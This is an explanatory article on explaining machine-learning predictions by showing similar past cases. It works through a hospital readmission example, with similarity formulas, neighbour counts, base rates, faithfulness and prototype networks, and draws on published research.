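# Explaining a prediction by similar past cases, and what can go wrong with nearest-neighbour evidence

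## What does it mean to explain a prediction by similar past cases?

Case-based explanation, which some researchers call example-based explanation, supports a computer's prediction by showing similar past cases and how they turned out. A bank's system might support a loan refusal by showing earlier loans that went unpaid, and a diagnostic system might show earlier scans with the diagnoses that later tests confirmed. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this and the other main kinds of explanation with a patient who may have Covid-19. A system can list how much each feature, such as lung capacity, counted towards the prediction. It can give a rule, such as an oxygen capacity below one value together with a carbon monoxide level above another. Or it can show that the patient's condition resembles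 that of earlier patients who had the disease and differs from that of patients who did not.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a patient who is about to go home will be readmitted within 30 days. Alongside the prediction, the doctor sees the 20 most similar past patients. Of these, 14 (70%) were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 15% of all the hospital's patients.

Each of those past patients is a *case*, a stored record of a past situation with its features (age, diagnosis, earlier admissions, test results) and usually its known outcome. The *case library* is the set of past cases that the system searches, and the patient about to go home is the *query case*, whose prediction needs explaining. A *similarity measure*, a formula that scores how alike two cases are, ranks the library against the query case. The closest cases are its *neighbours*, and *k* is the number of neighbours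 that the system retrieves, here 20. The *neighbour share* is the fraction of retrieved cases that had a given outcome, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurs in the whole population of interest, here 15%, so a random draw of 20 patients would contain about three readmissions.

### Three things a doctor might conclude

A doctor can take the count of 14 out of 20 in three ways. It can describe the model, which treated this patient and those twenty alike. It can be a fact about patients, that people like this one usually come back. Or it can be a reason to believe that this particular patient will come back. These readings are easy to confuse because all three hold when everything goes well, but with small changes to the story, some can hold while others fail.

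Suppose the search compares age, diagnosis and number of earlier admissions, while the model relied mostly on a blood test that the search leaves out. The twenty may still be a good sample of people of that age with that diagnosis, and 70% of such people may return. A doctor could then correctly conclude that patients like this one usually come back. But the model may have given several of the twenty a low risk, so the doctor would be wrong to conclude that it treated them alike.

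The reverse can also happen, where the model does treat the neighbours like this patient but their outcomes give the wrong frequency. Suppose the search compares patients using the model's internal representation, so that the twenty it finds are nearly identical to this one as far as the model is concerned. Suppose also that the hospital kept full records for everyone who came back but for only one in six of those who did not. If 1,000 patients like this one have gone home and 280 of them returned, the library holds those 280 and just 120 of the other 720. About 280 in 400, or 70%, of the neighbours found will therefore be patients who returned, although the true frequency is 28%.

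Even with a sound library and a search that follows the model, the prediction can fail. If 70% of such patients come back, 30% do not, and the doctor's screen shows six who did not. A prediction can also come true when nothing on the screen supported it, for example if the patient slips on the stairs at home, breaks a hip and is readmitted. A flat forecast of readmission is right if the patient returns, but a forecast of a 70% chance can be judged only from the outcomes of many such forecasts.

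In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* (2021), Gates and Leake draw part of this distinction in other words. They separate transparency, an understanding of how the system produced its answer, from justification, an understanding of why the answer is a good one. In *Case-Based Explanation* (2022), Leake writes that cases can help to establish trust in an answer or trust in a system, and that the requirements differ. For trust in an answer, he accepts cases from a search with no connection to the model, provided that similar problems in the field do have similar solutions and that the case library is sound. For trust in the system, the search must use the factors that drove the model's decision. Leake adds that the assurance about the answer holds only on average. This matters to the doctor, who has one patient to send home and could accept the 70% without knowing which group this patient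 will join.

### Polling neighbours, or illustrating another model

Whether the cases reveal anything about the model depends first on how the model works. Some models predict directly from similar cases. The simplest, *k-nearest-neighbours*, finds the k closest cases, counts their outcomes and predicts the most common one. If 14 of the 20 closest patients were readmitted, it predicts readmission. A doctor who had those 20 cases and knew the similarity measure could redo the calculation by hand. More refined versions also calculate their predictions from the cases. *CogCBR*, a 2026 system that screens people for neurodegenerative disease from the way they walk, gives closer cases more weight, and its designers regard the retrieved cases as the explanation. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that itself predicts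 from similar cases, designed to combine the strengths of neural networks and k-nearest-neighbours.

Such models are a small minority. *Position* (Dodge, 2022), a short paper against case-based explanation, cites a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Nearest-neighbour methods had no category of their own in the survey, and everything under "other" came to 3.3%. A hospital's readmission model is more likely to be a regression, a collection of decision trees or a neural network, which learns from past patients but doesn't look them up when it makes a prediction. To show similar cases for such a model, the hospital needs a *post-hoc explanation*, one that a separate procedure produces after the prediction. Here, the procedure searches the library for patients who resemble the query case.

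The two arrangements can look identical on the screen, with the same twenty rows and the same 14 returns, but the rows produced the prediction in one hospital and only illustrate it in the other.

A prediction made by simple majority vote among the nearest neighbours always matches most of them, but neighbours found by a post-hoc search can contradict the model's prediction. For example, a model may predict that a patient will be readmitted when only 6 of the 20 nearest patients were. Dodge and colleagues found such contradictions with a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. A typical explanation was that the training data contained 10 individuals identical to the defendant, Iliana, and that 6 of them had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the identical individuals had the outcome that the model predicted, so the explanation undermined the prediction.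 Dodge concludes that designers should not explain by cases unless the model is k-nearest-neighbours or something close to it. Dodge told an interviewer that it amounts to "lying to people" to present neighbours as though the model had used them.

Leake replies that this describes only the crudest version. A search can use the model's own weighting of the features, and the retrieved cases then carry some information about how the model works. Researchers can test how much they carry, a property called *faithfulness*. The objection is also narrower than Dodge's conclusion suggests, because it applies only to reading the twenty patients as a report on the model. A hospital could openly offer them as a second source of evidence, labelled as such, without deceiving anyone, and it would then be useful to see where they contradict the model. If the model predicts readmission but 14 of the 20 nearest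 patients stayed at home, either the model has picked up something that the search misses or one of the two has gone wrong, so the doctor has reason to look again.

### Where the idea came from

Nearest-neighbour methods were first developed in statistics to classify observations, not to explain predictions. *Discriminatory Analysis* (Fix and Hodges, 1951), a report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine, considered how to assign a new observation to one of two groups. The usual methods assumed that the measurements in each group followed a known type of distribution, typically the normal distribution. Fix and Hodges wanted a rule that would work without this assumption. They suggested choosing a number k, drawing a region around the new observation just large enough to hold k known points from the two groups together, and counting how many came from each. They compared each count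 with the size of its group, so that a group would not win merely by being larger.

They saw that a small region holds too few points for the proportions to be accurate, while a large one includes points too far away to be informative. Their proof requires k, the number of neighbours, to increase without limit as the data grow, while k divided by the total number of points shrinks towards zero. Setting k to the square root of the number of cases meets both conditions, giving 100 neighbours out of 10,000 cases and 1,000 out of a million. The rule's decisions then come to agree with those of the best procedure available to someone who knew both curves exactly. The proof also requires the curves to be continuous around the new observation, which means in practice that points very close together have nearly the same chances of belonging to each group.

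In *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967), Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that, with unlimited data, copying the outcome of the single nearest case has an error rate of at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the error rate of the best possible rule for choosing between two outcomes. If the best possible rule is wrong 10% of the time, copying the nearest case is wrong at most 18% of the time. A hospital with a few thousand records cannot rely on this bound, because it is guaranteed only with unlimited data.

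Artificial intelligence researchers came to the same idea from psychology. *Case-based reasoning* solves a new problem by retrieving and adapting the solutions of old ones. It took much of its inspiration from Roger Schank's work in the early 1980s on how one experience reminds people of another. Leake's *CBR in Context* (1996) opens with a two-year-old on a walk whose father asks which way to turn. The child picks the direction that led to the supermarket the day before and explains, "I have a memory: Buy donut." The method assumes that similar problems have similar solutions, which is roughly the continuity assumption that Fix and Hodges needed, stated informally.

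When an outcome depends heavily on luck, the assumption has to be weaker. Leake discusses a car-insurance explanation, from an experiment by other researchers, that cites a single earlier customer, Claire, who had one accident in the following year. Leake thinks a reader is justified in doubting this explanation, because accidents are so much a matter of chance. Readmissions also involve chance. Citing twenty patients is better than citing one, because a count requires only that similar patients are readmitted at similar rates, not that they all have the same outcome.

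Lawyers have argued from cases for far longer. *CBR in Context* gives the example of a tax lawyer seeking a home-office deduction for a client, who cites earlier cases in which the deduction was allowed and must also show that they are more relevant than the cases in which it was not. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, trace example-based explanation to the same principle, that similar cases deserve similar treatment and a precedent binds unless the new case differs from it in some significant way. The analogy makes the hospital's screen look slightly more authoritative than it is. A court that follows precedent makes similar cases end alike because it decides the outcome, but nobody decides that the patient will come back because 14 others did. The legal habit of bringing up contrary cases still applies, and a display that includes the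 six patients who stayed at home is fairer than one that shows only a well-chosen match.

In *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods* (1999), Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed extending explanation by cases to models that do not themselves use cases, such as neural networks and decision trees. The trained model itself measures similarity, so two patients count as alike if a neural network represents them internally in much the same way. Caruana and colleagues had medicine in mind, where training and daily practice make people good at interpreting cases.

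### Why it appealed to its advocates

The early argument for explaining predictions by past cases was about user acceptance. According to *CBR in Context*, neural networks could not explain their decisions, and rule-based systems could explain theirs only by rules that users might not understand or accept. A case-based system could show what had happened before. In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) quoted that argument and applied it to models that do not reason from cases. They gave three reasons: the evidence is real, the form of the explanation is fixed and simple, and people find reasoning by analogy natural.

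The appeal to real evidence is the strongest of these, up to a point. Users have to take a rule on trust, whereas the fourteen patients existed and did come back. But those patients may or may not resemble the present one in the ways that matter, as Nugent and Cunningham acknowledged. A similarity measure can contain a good deal of expert knowledge, and a novice who lacks it may not see why a case is relevant. They also cite McSherry's warning that a shared feature may count against the prediction. Suppose that the patient and a similar patient who was readmitted both live with a relative who looks after them, which makes a return less likely. A doctor who sees the match next to the word "readmitted" could easily take it for a risk factor.

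The argument that cases have a fixed and simple form was a reply to a rival method, in which a readable model, usually a set of rules or a decision tree, imitates the opaque one. The imitation has to be simple to be readable, so it misses much of what the original does. Nugent and Cunningham cite a 1998 result by Domingos in which a readable stand-in for an ensemble, a group of models that predict together, kept only 60% of the ensemble's improvement. Cases avoid this trade-off because a patient record is no harder to read when the model is complicated. But this also weakens the argument, because twenty patient records look the same whether the model is a three-line rule or a network with millions of parameters, and being able to read them doesn't show that anyone understands the model.

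As evidence that explaining by cases is natural, *CBR in Context* cites studies of car mechanics and physicians who reason from remembered cases. These experts had lived through the cases themselves, which is different from seeing twenty strangers' cases on a screen. For a long time, few researchers checked whether the findings carry over. Of the sixteen projects that Gates and Leake surveyed, five had evaluated their explanations with human subjects. Meanwhile, some advocates had become more cautious. By 2009, Cunningham and Nugent reported in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that simply supplying the nearest neighbour had shortcomings, and that a system should select cases for how useful they are as explanations.

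## How does a system decide which past cases to show?

Before the system can show the doctor twenty past patients, the hospital has to decide how to describe each patient in the library, how to score the similarity between two patients, where to cut off the ranked list, and which of the remaining cases to display. Each decision can change the count of 14 out of 20, even if the patients themselves don't change.

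The system first needs a description of each case. The simplest is a row of features, and the search ignores anything the row omits. If the system predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, the row should hold only what staff knew on the day of discharge, because the new case has no later information to compare. Each past case also needs a known outcome, and a patient discharged last week may not have one until the 30 days have passed. In some fields, nobody ever establishes the outcome for certain. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, give money laundering as an example and recommend showing unverified cases in a different colour.

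### Scoring two patients feature by feature

For rows of features, many systems use some version of a formula that Bridge and Cummins (2005) set out in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*. Each feature gets its own score between 0 and 1. For a number such as age, the score is 1 minus the difference between the two patients divided by the feature's range (its largest allowed value minus its smallest). For a category such as diagnosis, the score is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The overall similarity is a weighted average:

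similarity = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here each s is a feature's score and each w is that feature's weight. The table compares two past patients with the query case, using a range of 80 years for age and 10 for earlier admissions.

| Feature | Query case | Patient A | A's score | Patient B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | 66 | 1 − 4/80 = 0.95 | 46 | 1 − 24/80 = 0.70 |
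| Earlier admissions | 4 | 2 | 1 − 2/10 = 0.80 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Diagnosis | heart failure | heart failure | 1.00 | heart failure | 1.00 |

With equal weights, A scores 0.917 and B scores 0.900, so A is the closer neighbour. If the hospital gives age a weight of 1, diagnosis 2 and earlier admissions 3, A falls to 0.892 and B rises to 0.950, so B becomes the closer neighbour.

The ranges act as hidden weights. If one unusual patient with 40 earlier admissions widens the admissions range from 10 to 40, a gap of two admissions lowers the admissions similarity by 0.05 instead of 0.20. That one patient's record would raise A's equal-weight score from 0.917 to 0.967.

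The all-or-nothing rule for categories is often too crude. Bridge and Cummins worked with data on drinkers that recorded each person's last meal as none, a snack, lunch or a full meal. Under the all-or-nothing rule, no meal is equally unlike a snack and a full meal. Placing the four categories in order and counting the steps between them gives no meal a similarity of 2/3 to a snack and 1/3 to lunch. A hospital could do the same with stages of kidney disease.

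Someone also has to choose the weights. *Methodology for development of an expert system to derive knowledge* describes a tool for planning nature-based environmental projects, which lets users choose the weights and uses equal weights if they have no preference. Before comparing projects, the tool keeps only those that used a measure its neural network had predicted and the user had selected. That makes sense for a planner who wants examples of one kind of project. But if the hospital's search kept only patients with the predicted outcome, 20 out of 20 would have returned, whatever the true risk.

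### Comparing embeddings

Doctors' notes and scans don't fit neatly into a row of features. For these, a system usually compares *embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which a trained model represents each case. An embedding often has hundreds of numbers, and no single one need have a meaning that a doctor could name. The common measure is *cosine similarity*, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

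cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of an arrow is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the query case has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and a past patient has (1, 2, 2), the top line is (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (2 × 2) = 8. Both arrows have length 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. Similarity ranges from −1, for arrows in opposite directions, to 1, for arrows in the same direction.

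Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding. A patient with the embedding (4, 2, 4) has the maximum similarity of 1 to the query case, (2, 1, 2), although every number is twice as large. Whether that matters depends on what the model encodes in the length.

### Taking the measure from the model

Feature weights set by hand may have little to do with how the model being explained makes its predictions. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a fraud-detection decision tree that first splits payments by whether the amount exceeds $10,000. The feature formula would rate two otherwise identical payments of $9,990 and $10,010 as near-perfect matches, but the tree sends them down different branches and may apply entirely different rules to them.

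In 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed using the trained model to measure similarity. With a decision tree, the search can count two patients as alike if they end up at the same leaf. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) uses a simple version for neural networks, in which similarity is the share of hidden neurons in the same on-or-off state for both inputs. If 180 of 200 neurons match, the similarity is 0.9. The reasoning is that in many networks, all inputs with the same on-off pattern pass through the same linear formula. But two patients with the same pattern can still have different predicted risks, because their input values differ.

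Nugent and Cunningham's method needs no access to the model's internals. It creates artificial cases by altering the query case one feature at a time, runs the model on each and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most influence to the artificial cases closest to the query. The size of each coefficient then becomes that feature's weight in a search of the library of real cases, so the weights are specific to each query. In their blood-alcohol example, the amount drunk was the only feature that mattered for a man who had drunk nothing, so the search ignored differences in body weight. For a man who had drunk 9.9 units, body weight did matter, as did sex, the last meal and the time spent drinking.

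These coefficients show how sensitive the prediction is to a feature, but not the feature's *contribution*, which is how much its actual value added to the prediction. If a linear model adds 5 percentage points of risk per earlier admission, the coefficient is the same for everyone, but earlier admissions contribute 20 points for a patient with four and nothing for a patient with none. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, argued that contributions are the better basis for a search. A *twin system* pairs a neural network, which makes the prediction, with a nearest-neighbour search over the same data, which finds cases to explain it. Their version estimates the contributions for the query and every case in the library, then looks for cases whose contributions match the query's.

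To compare methods, Kenny and Keane measured how often the neighbours' vote gave the same answer as the network. Across seven data sets, the average was 91.1% for an unweighted search, 93.3% for the local linear method and 99.0% for the best contribution method. In image tests, a search on neuron activity matched the network 84.9% of the time and a search on contributions 99.6%. The gap was widest for the most complex network, at 70.5% against 98.4%. These results count against comparing raw internal activity, much of which is irrelevant to the particular prediction. The near-perfect figures are less impressive than they look because contributions roughly add up to the model's output, so two cases with nearly the same contributions will almost always get similar predictions. Kenny and Keane also removed training cases that the network had misclassified, which raised agreement but did not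 change the ranking of the methods.

Weerts and colleagues applied a similar idea to fraud alerts using SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among the features and works with many kinds of model. They also tested whether the neighbours helped to tell true alerts from false ones, which is closer to what the doctor needs. Simulated analysts based their confidence in an alert on how many of its neighbours were genuine. Matching SHAP values worked better than matching the features themselves on three of four data sets, but on one of those three the simulated analysts did worse on average than the model's own confidence score.

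A search on contributions can produce neighbours who look odd to a doctor. If age adds about the same amount to the predicted risk for everyone between 50 and 80, a man of 52 may appear beside a woman of 79. Weerts and colleagues tried to address this with similarity measures that combine feature values with the model's weights.

*NObSP* (2026) compares feature contributions by cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size. Suppose three features add 2, 1 and 2 percentage points to one patient's risk, and 20, 10 and 20 to another's. The cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, although the features add 5 points in total for the first patient and 50 for the second. A doctor who took that score to mean that the model treated the two patients alike would be badly misled.

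### Networks that learn the search

A system can also make the search part of the model and train both together. In the network by Ye and colleagues, each stored case has its own learned feature weights, radius and voting weight. The network measures the distance from the query to each case it compares, and activates a case only if the query falls within that case's radius. Active cases vote for their own outcomes. The network predicts the outcome with the most support and displays the cases that voted. Training adjusts the weights and radii to reduce errors.

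Ye and colleagues built an artificial data set to show why local weights matter. Each point has two features, and its location determines which one decides the outcome. A standard neural network got 67.3% right, while theirs got 93.2% by learning one set of weights that ignores the first feature and another that ignores the second. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their network scored 68.8%, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary image network of similar design and 33.9% for k-nearest-neighbours without learned features. Its advantage over k-nearest-neighbours depended on training all its parts together. When Ye and colleagues attached their search to ready-made image features, it scored 58.5%, below the 64.7% of a plain nearest-neighbour vote on the same features.

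Counting the outcomes of the active cases can mislead a hospital using this design. Some cases have more voting weight than others, so 14 returns among 20 active cases would not mean that 70% of the vote went to readmission. When a library is too large to search in full, the network compares the query with a sample drawn evenly from each outcome. In a hospital where 15% of patients return, returning patients would make up half of that sample, which inflates any count of returns.

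Other recent work leaves the network unchanged and looks for the cases behind its output. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) splits a trained network's decision into contributions from individual training cases and works out when their sum is consistent with that decision. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) starts from estimates of how strongly each training example influenced a prediction, rather than how closely it resembles the input. These estimates rank the entire training set, which has too many examples to read, so the paper scores selections of 1, 5, 10 or 25 examples as explanations, without assuming that the top-ranked examples make the best set.

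### A fixed number or a minimum similarity

After ranking the past cases by similarity, the system must choose how many to show. With a fixed k of 20, it shows the 20 closest cases, however dissimilar they are. These may be close matches for a 70-year-old with heart failure, but a 24-year-old with a rare metabolic disorder may get 20 patients who have little in common with her beyond being in hospital. The system shows 20 cases either way, so the number shown doesn't indicate how close the matches are.

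The alternative is a *similarity threshold*, the least similarity that a past case must have to count as evidence. Ye and colleagues argue for their learned radius on the grounds that a fixed k returns neighbours however far away they are, while a fixed range returns only nearby cases. But the number of cases is then unpredictable. The same threshold might admit 600 past heart patients for one prediction and none for the 24-year-old's.

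If the system reports an empty result clearly, the doctor learns that the library has no precedent for this patient and that the model's prediction is based on patterns learned from other kinds of people. McSherry (2005), in *Explanation in Recommender Systems*, describes a shopping system that also identifies the combination of requirements that nothing matches, such as a laptop with a 19-inch screen. A hospital system could likewise report that it has no patients under 30 with this disorder, which would help the doctor more than a blank panel.

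A threshold can be based on how far apart the cases in the library usually are. *Patient Similarity in Prediction Models Based on Health Data*, a 2017 review, describes a system that took its cut-off from the distribution of distances between pairs of patients. The system predicted better than several conventional methods, including logistic regression and case-based reasoning without that refinement. A hospital can also combine a threshold with a display limit by counting every patient who meets the threshold, showing at most 20 of them and stating both numbers. If only four patients qualify, the doctor should see that number, because a proportion based on four patients is much less reliable than one based on forty.

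Some systems make the cutoff less abrupt by giving closer cases more influence. *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes an average that weights each case in proportion to its similarity, then adjusts for how each case differs from the one in question. The choice of weighting can change the result considerably. If the 14 patients who returned each have a similarity of 0.80 to the query case, and the six who stayed at home each have 0.95, weighting by similarity lowers the share who returned from 70% to 66% (11.2 out of 16.9). Weerts and colleagues instead weighted each case by 1 divided by its distance. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the 14 count for 5 each and the six for 20 each, and the share drops to 37%.

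We can't tell from the arithmetic which figure is right. In simulations by Weerts and colleagues, ignoring distance gave the worst results on every data set, which is a reason to weight cases by distance in some way. But a hospital would have to test which weighting predicts best on its own records.

### Why a score of 0.9 has no fixed meaning

A similarity score depends on how it is calculated, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that two patients are 90% alike or that there is a 90% chance they will have the same outcome. In the examples above, Patient A's score varied from 0.892 to 0.967 depending on the weights and one outlier. Scores based on embeddings can be even more misleading. If every patient's embedding contains the same large number, perhaps because every record comes from the same hospital and follows the same template, the embeddings all point in roughly the same direction. For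 example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they share only the first number.

To learn what a similarity score means, the hospital can treat each past patient in turn as the query case, pair the patient with others in the library and group the pairs by score. Within each group, it takes the pairs in which the first patient returned and finds how often the second did too. If the base rate is 15% and the second patient also returned in 15% of these pairs scoring about 0.9, then a score of 0.9 carries no information about readmission. If the figure is 50%, the score is informative, and the hospital has some basis for a threshold. With a 15% base rate, two patients picked at random have the same outcome 74.5% of the time, mostly because neither returns, so simply counting matching outcomes is a poor test. The findings apply only to the similarity measure and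 library tested, so the hospital needs to repeat the check after any change of weights or embeddings.

### Why the nearest case may not be the best one to show

Few doctors will read twenty records, so a system may pick out one or two for a closer look. Cunningham and Nugent wanted systems to choose these cases for their usefulness as explanations, and the most useful case can differ from the most similar one. For example, if a friend wanted to persuade you that you were over the legal limit for driving, someone just like you who had failed a breath test would be good evidence. Bridge and Cummins argue that without such a match, your friend should look for someone who failed despite having drunk less than you or weighing more. You would reason that if that person was over the limit, you must be too.

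Such a case lies between the query case and the *decision boundary*, the line at which the prediction would switch. In a 2004 experiment reported by Bridge and Cummins, Doyle and colleagues asked an expert to choose between a case of this kind and the nearest neighbour. The expert preferred the case nearer the boundary in eight out of nine comparisons, and in the ninth the nearest neighbour was identical to the query. Their method needs an expert to specify which differences strengthen the argument for each feature and each outcome, so five features and two outcomes require ten specifications.

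Bridge and Cummins found a method that needs no knowledge beyond the similarity measure already in use. In its simplest form, their system first finds a case close to the query but with the opposite outcome. Then, among the cases with the predicted outcome, it picks the one most similar to that opposite case. The chosen case tends to be near the boundary between the two outcomes. They tried the method on records of 127 people whose breath they had tested in Dublin pubs. Of 30 staff and students, 27 found its choices more convincing than those of the earlier method, and two preferred the earlier one. However, every prediction in the experiment was correct, and the method may make wrong predictions more convincing too.

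The argument also works better for blood alcohol than for hospital readmission. Weight, sex, drinks, food and time largely determine blood alcohol, so a lighter drinker who failed the test is evidence about a heavier one. A healthier patient who came back to hospital may just have had bad luck. Where patients who returned are thoroughly mixed with patients who did not, as with the 14 and the six, there may be no clear boundary for a case to lie near.

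Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, chose cases typical of the predicted class. They used handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that their participants did not know. When a model misreads a digit, its nearest neighbours tend to be oddly written examples of the wrong digit, which make the mistake look reasonable, whereas typical examples make the mismatch plain. In a study with 98 people, those who saw typical examples rated the model's mistakes as less correct (2.49 on a five-point scale) than those who saw nearest neighbours did (2.83). Ratings of its correct answers hardly differed. A drawback is that typical examples are less related to the case being explained, because the formula ranks candidates by their closeness to an average image of the predicted digit, not to the query.

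### Marking what counts against the prediction, and showing a contrast

Whichever case the system shows, the doctor still has to work out which of its features matter and whether each supports or opposes the prediction. McSherry warned that a shared feature may count against the prediction, and this applies to boundary cases and typical cases as much as to nearest neighbours. According to Nugent and Cunningham, his remedy was to fit a simple statistical model to the whole library and use it to label each feature as supporting or opposing the outcome. They cite the objection that this method can miss interactions, where a feature's effect depends on the others. For example, living with a relative may protect a patient who needs help with medicines but make no difference to one who doesn't.

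Nugent and Cunningham used their local linear formula instead, and also used it to explain differences. In one example, the model predicted a blood-alcohol reading of 26 for a man whose closest match had a reading of 21. The accompanying text explained that the other man had drunk slightly less over a longer time, and that both facts lowered his reading. At the hospital, the doctor would not have to guess if the system added a note such as "this patient had two more earlier admissions, which raises the predicted risk". The note would describe the model's behaviour, but would not show that earlier admissions cause later ones.

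A contrasting case can make the relevant features easier to see. Kenny and Keane give the example of a handwritten "4" whose nearest neighbour of another class is a "9". Comparing the two shows that the gap at the top of the "4" distinguishes it from the "9". *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) calculates this kind of contrast for every feature. The method finds the nearest cases with the predicted outcome and the nearest with the other outcome, then subtracts the query's distance to the first group from its distance to the second. If the patient differs by one earlier admission from the nearest patients who returned and by three from the nearest who did not, earlier admissions favour the prediction by two. If the patient's age differs by six years from both groups, age favours neither outcome.

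When several answers are possible, a system can show contrasting cases for each of the most likely ones. *PCNN* (2025) describes a second network that compares a photograph with its nearest neighbours from each of the original model's most probable classes, then uses the comparison to revise the model's confidence. The contrasting cases illustrated the prediction and also improved accuracy in distinguishing bird species, dog breeds and car models.

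In the hospital example, the closest patient who stayed at home may not differ from the query case in any way that matters. The doctor should then conclude that the outcome is uncertain for similar patients, rather than search for a detail that explains why the other patient stayed at home. One contrasting case cannot show how uncertain the outcome is. The doctor needs the count of 14 out of 20, taken from the ranked list before the system selects any cases by outcome. The screen can also show a boundary case, a typical case and a contrasting case if it labels them as illustrations and leaves them out of the count.

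## Do the retrieved cases show how the model reached its prediction?

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed. It is easiest to establish when the model predicts by a vote among the cases it shows, and hardest when a search finds the cases after the model has made its prediction. Prototype networks fall in between. They score how closely parts of the input resemble stored fragments of training cases, then combine the scores to make a prediction.

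### When the cases are the computation

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, write the k-nearest-neighbours vote as a sum over every stored case. In slightly simpler notation:

f(x) = y₁c₁ + y₂c₂ + … + yₙcₙ

Here x is the query case, and each y is a stored case's outcome, +1 for a patient who returned and −1 for one who did not. Each c is 1 if the stored case is among the k nearest to x, and 0 otherwise. The model predicts readmission if the total is positive. With 14 patients who returned and six who did not, the total is 14 − 6 = 8. The calculation uses nothing else, so the list of twenty cases is a complete account of it.

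Even so, the prediction did not depend on any single patient on the list. If the hospital deleted one of the 14, the 21st-nearest patient would move up, and the vote would be 13 to 7 at worst. Reversing the prediction would take at least five such replacements.

The list also doesn't show why these twenty cases were close to the query case. The reason may be age, earlier admissions or some feature that has no bearing on readmission. To find out, Bley and colleagues had to build a separate method. It rewrites the vote as an equivalent neural network that compares pairs of neighbours with opposite outcomes, then traces the prediction back through the network to give each feature a share. They tested the shares by removing features in order of claimed importance and recording how soon the prediction flipped. Their method did better than general-purpose ones such as SHAP and required about two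 extra runs of the model.

### Prototype networks and the two penguins

Most prototype networks classify images and descend from ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. ProtoPNet first uses an ordinary image network to turn the picture into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. It then measures the distance d from every patch to each of its prototypes, which are also lists of numbers, and converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is exact. For each prototype, the network keeps only the score of the best-matching patch. It multiplies these scores by learned weights, adds them up for each class and predicts the class with the highest total.

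Training forces every prototype to coincide with a patch from a real training image, as *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains. The network can therefore show the user part of a training photograph, such as a beak, next to the matching part of the new image.

Similarity to the prototypes is part of the calculation in a prototype-based network, but the display usually shows only the few strongest matches. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) showed that inputs with different predictions can therefore have the same explanation. Their example is a network with five prototypes that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins.

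| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, first image | Score, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Total for royal** | | | **115** | **115** |

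The network classifies the first bird as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor. If the display shows only the strongest match, both birds get the same explanation, a royal penguin's beak with a score of 8, even though this match supports a different species from the one predicted for the second bird.

As a remedy, Soria and colleagues propose adding facts until no other prediction is possible. They call the result an *abductive latent explanation*, a set of conditions on the network's internal representation that guarantees the same prediction for every input that meets them. The simplest version adds prototypes in order of score. After each addition, it gives the remaining prototypes the scores least favourable to the prediction. Those that favour a rival class get the highest score they could have, which is the lowest score already on the list, and those that favour the predicted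 class get zero. If the predicted class still wins against every rival, the explanation is complete.

For the first penguin, the royal beak alone fails this check. The two emperor prototypes and the black back could each score as much as 8, and the emperor would then win by 216 to 120. Adding the next-highest score, the 3 for the emperor neck patch, means that every remaining score is at most 3, and the royal penguin wins by at least 95 to 81. The explanation now depends on a weak match with the other species, so it no longer fits the second penguin, whose neck patch scores 7.

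Real networks need far longer explanations. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNet models on seven image collections, with ten prototypes for each class. On photographs of 200 bird species, a guaranteed explanation needed an average of 239 prototypes out of about 2,000. Car models needed 25, and handwritten digits were the only collection that needed fewer than ten. Wrong predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones, with 352 compared to 217 for the birds.

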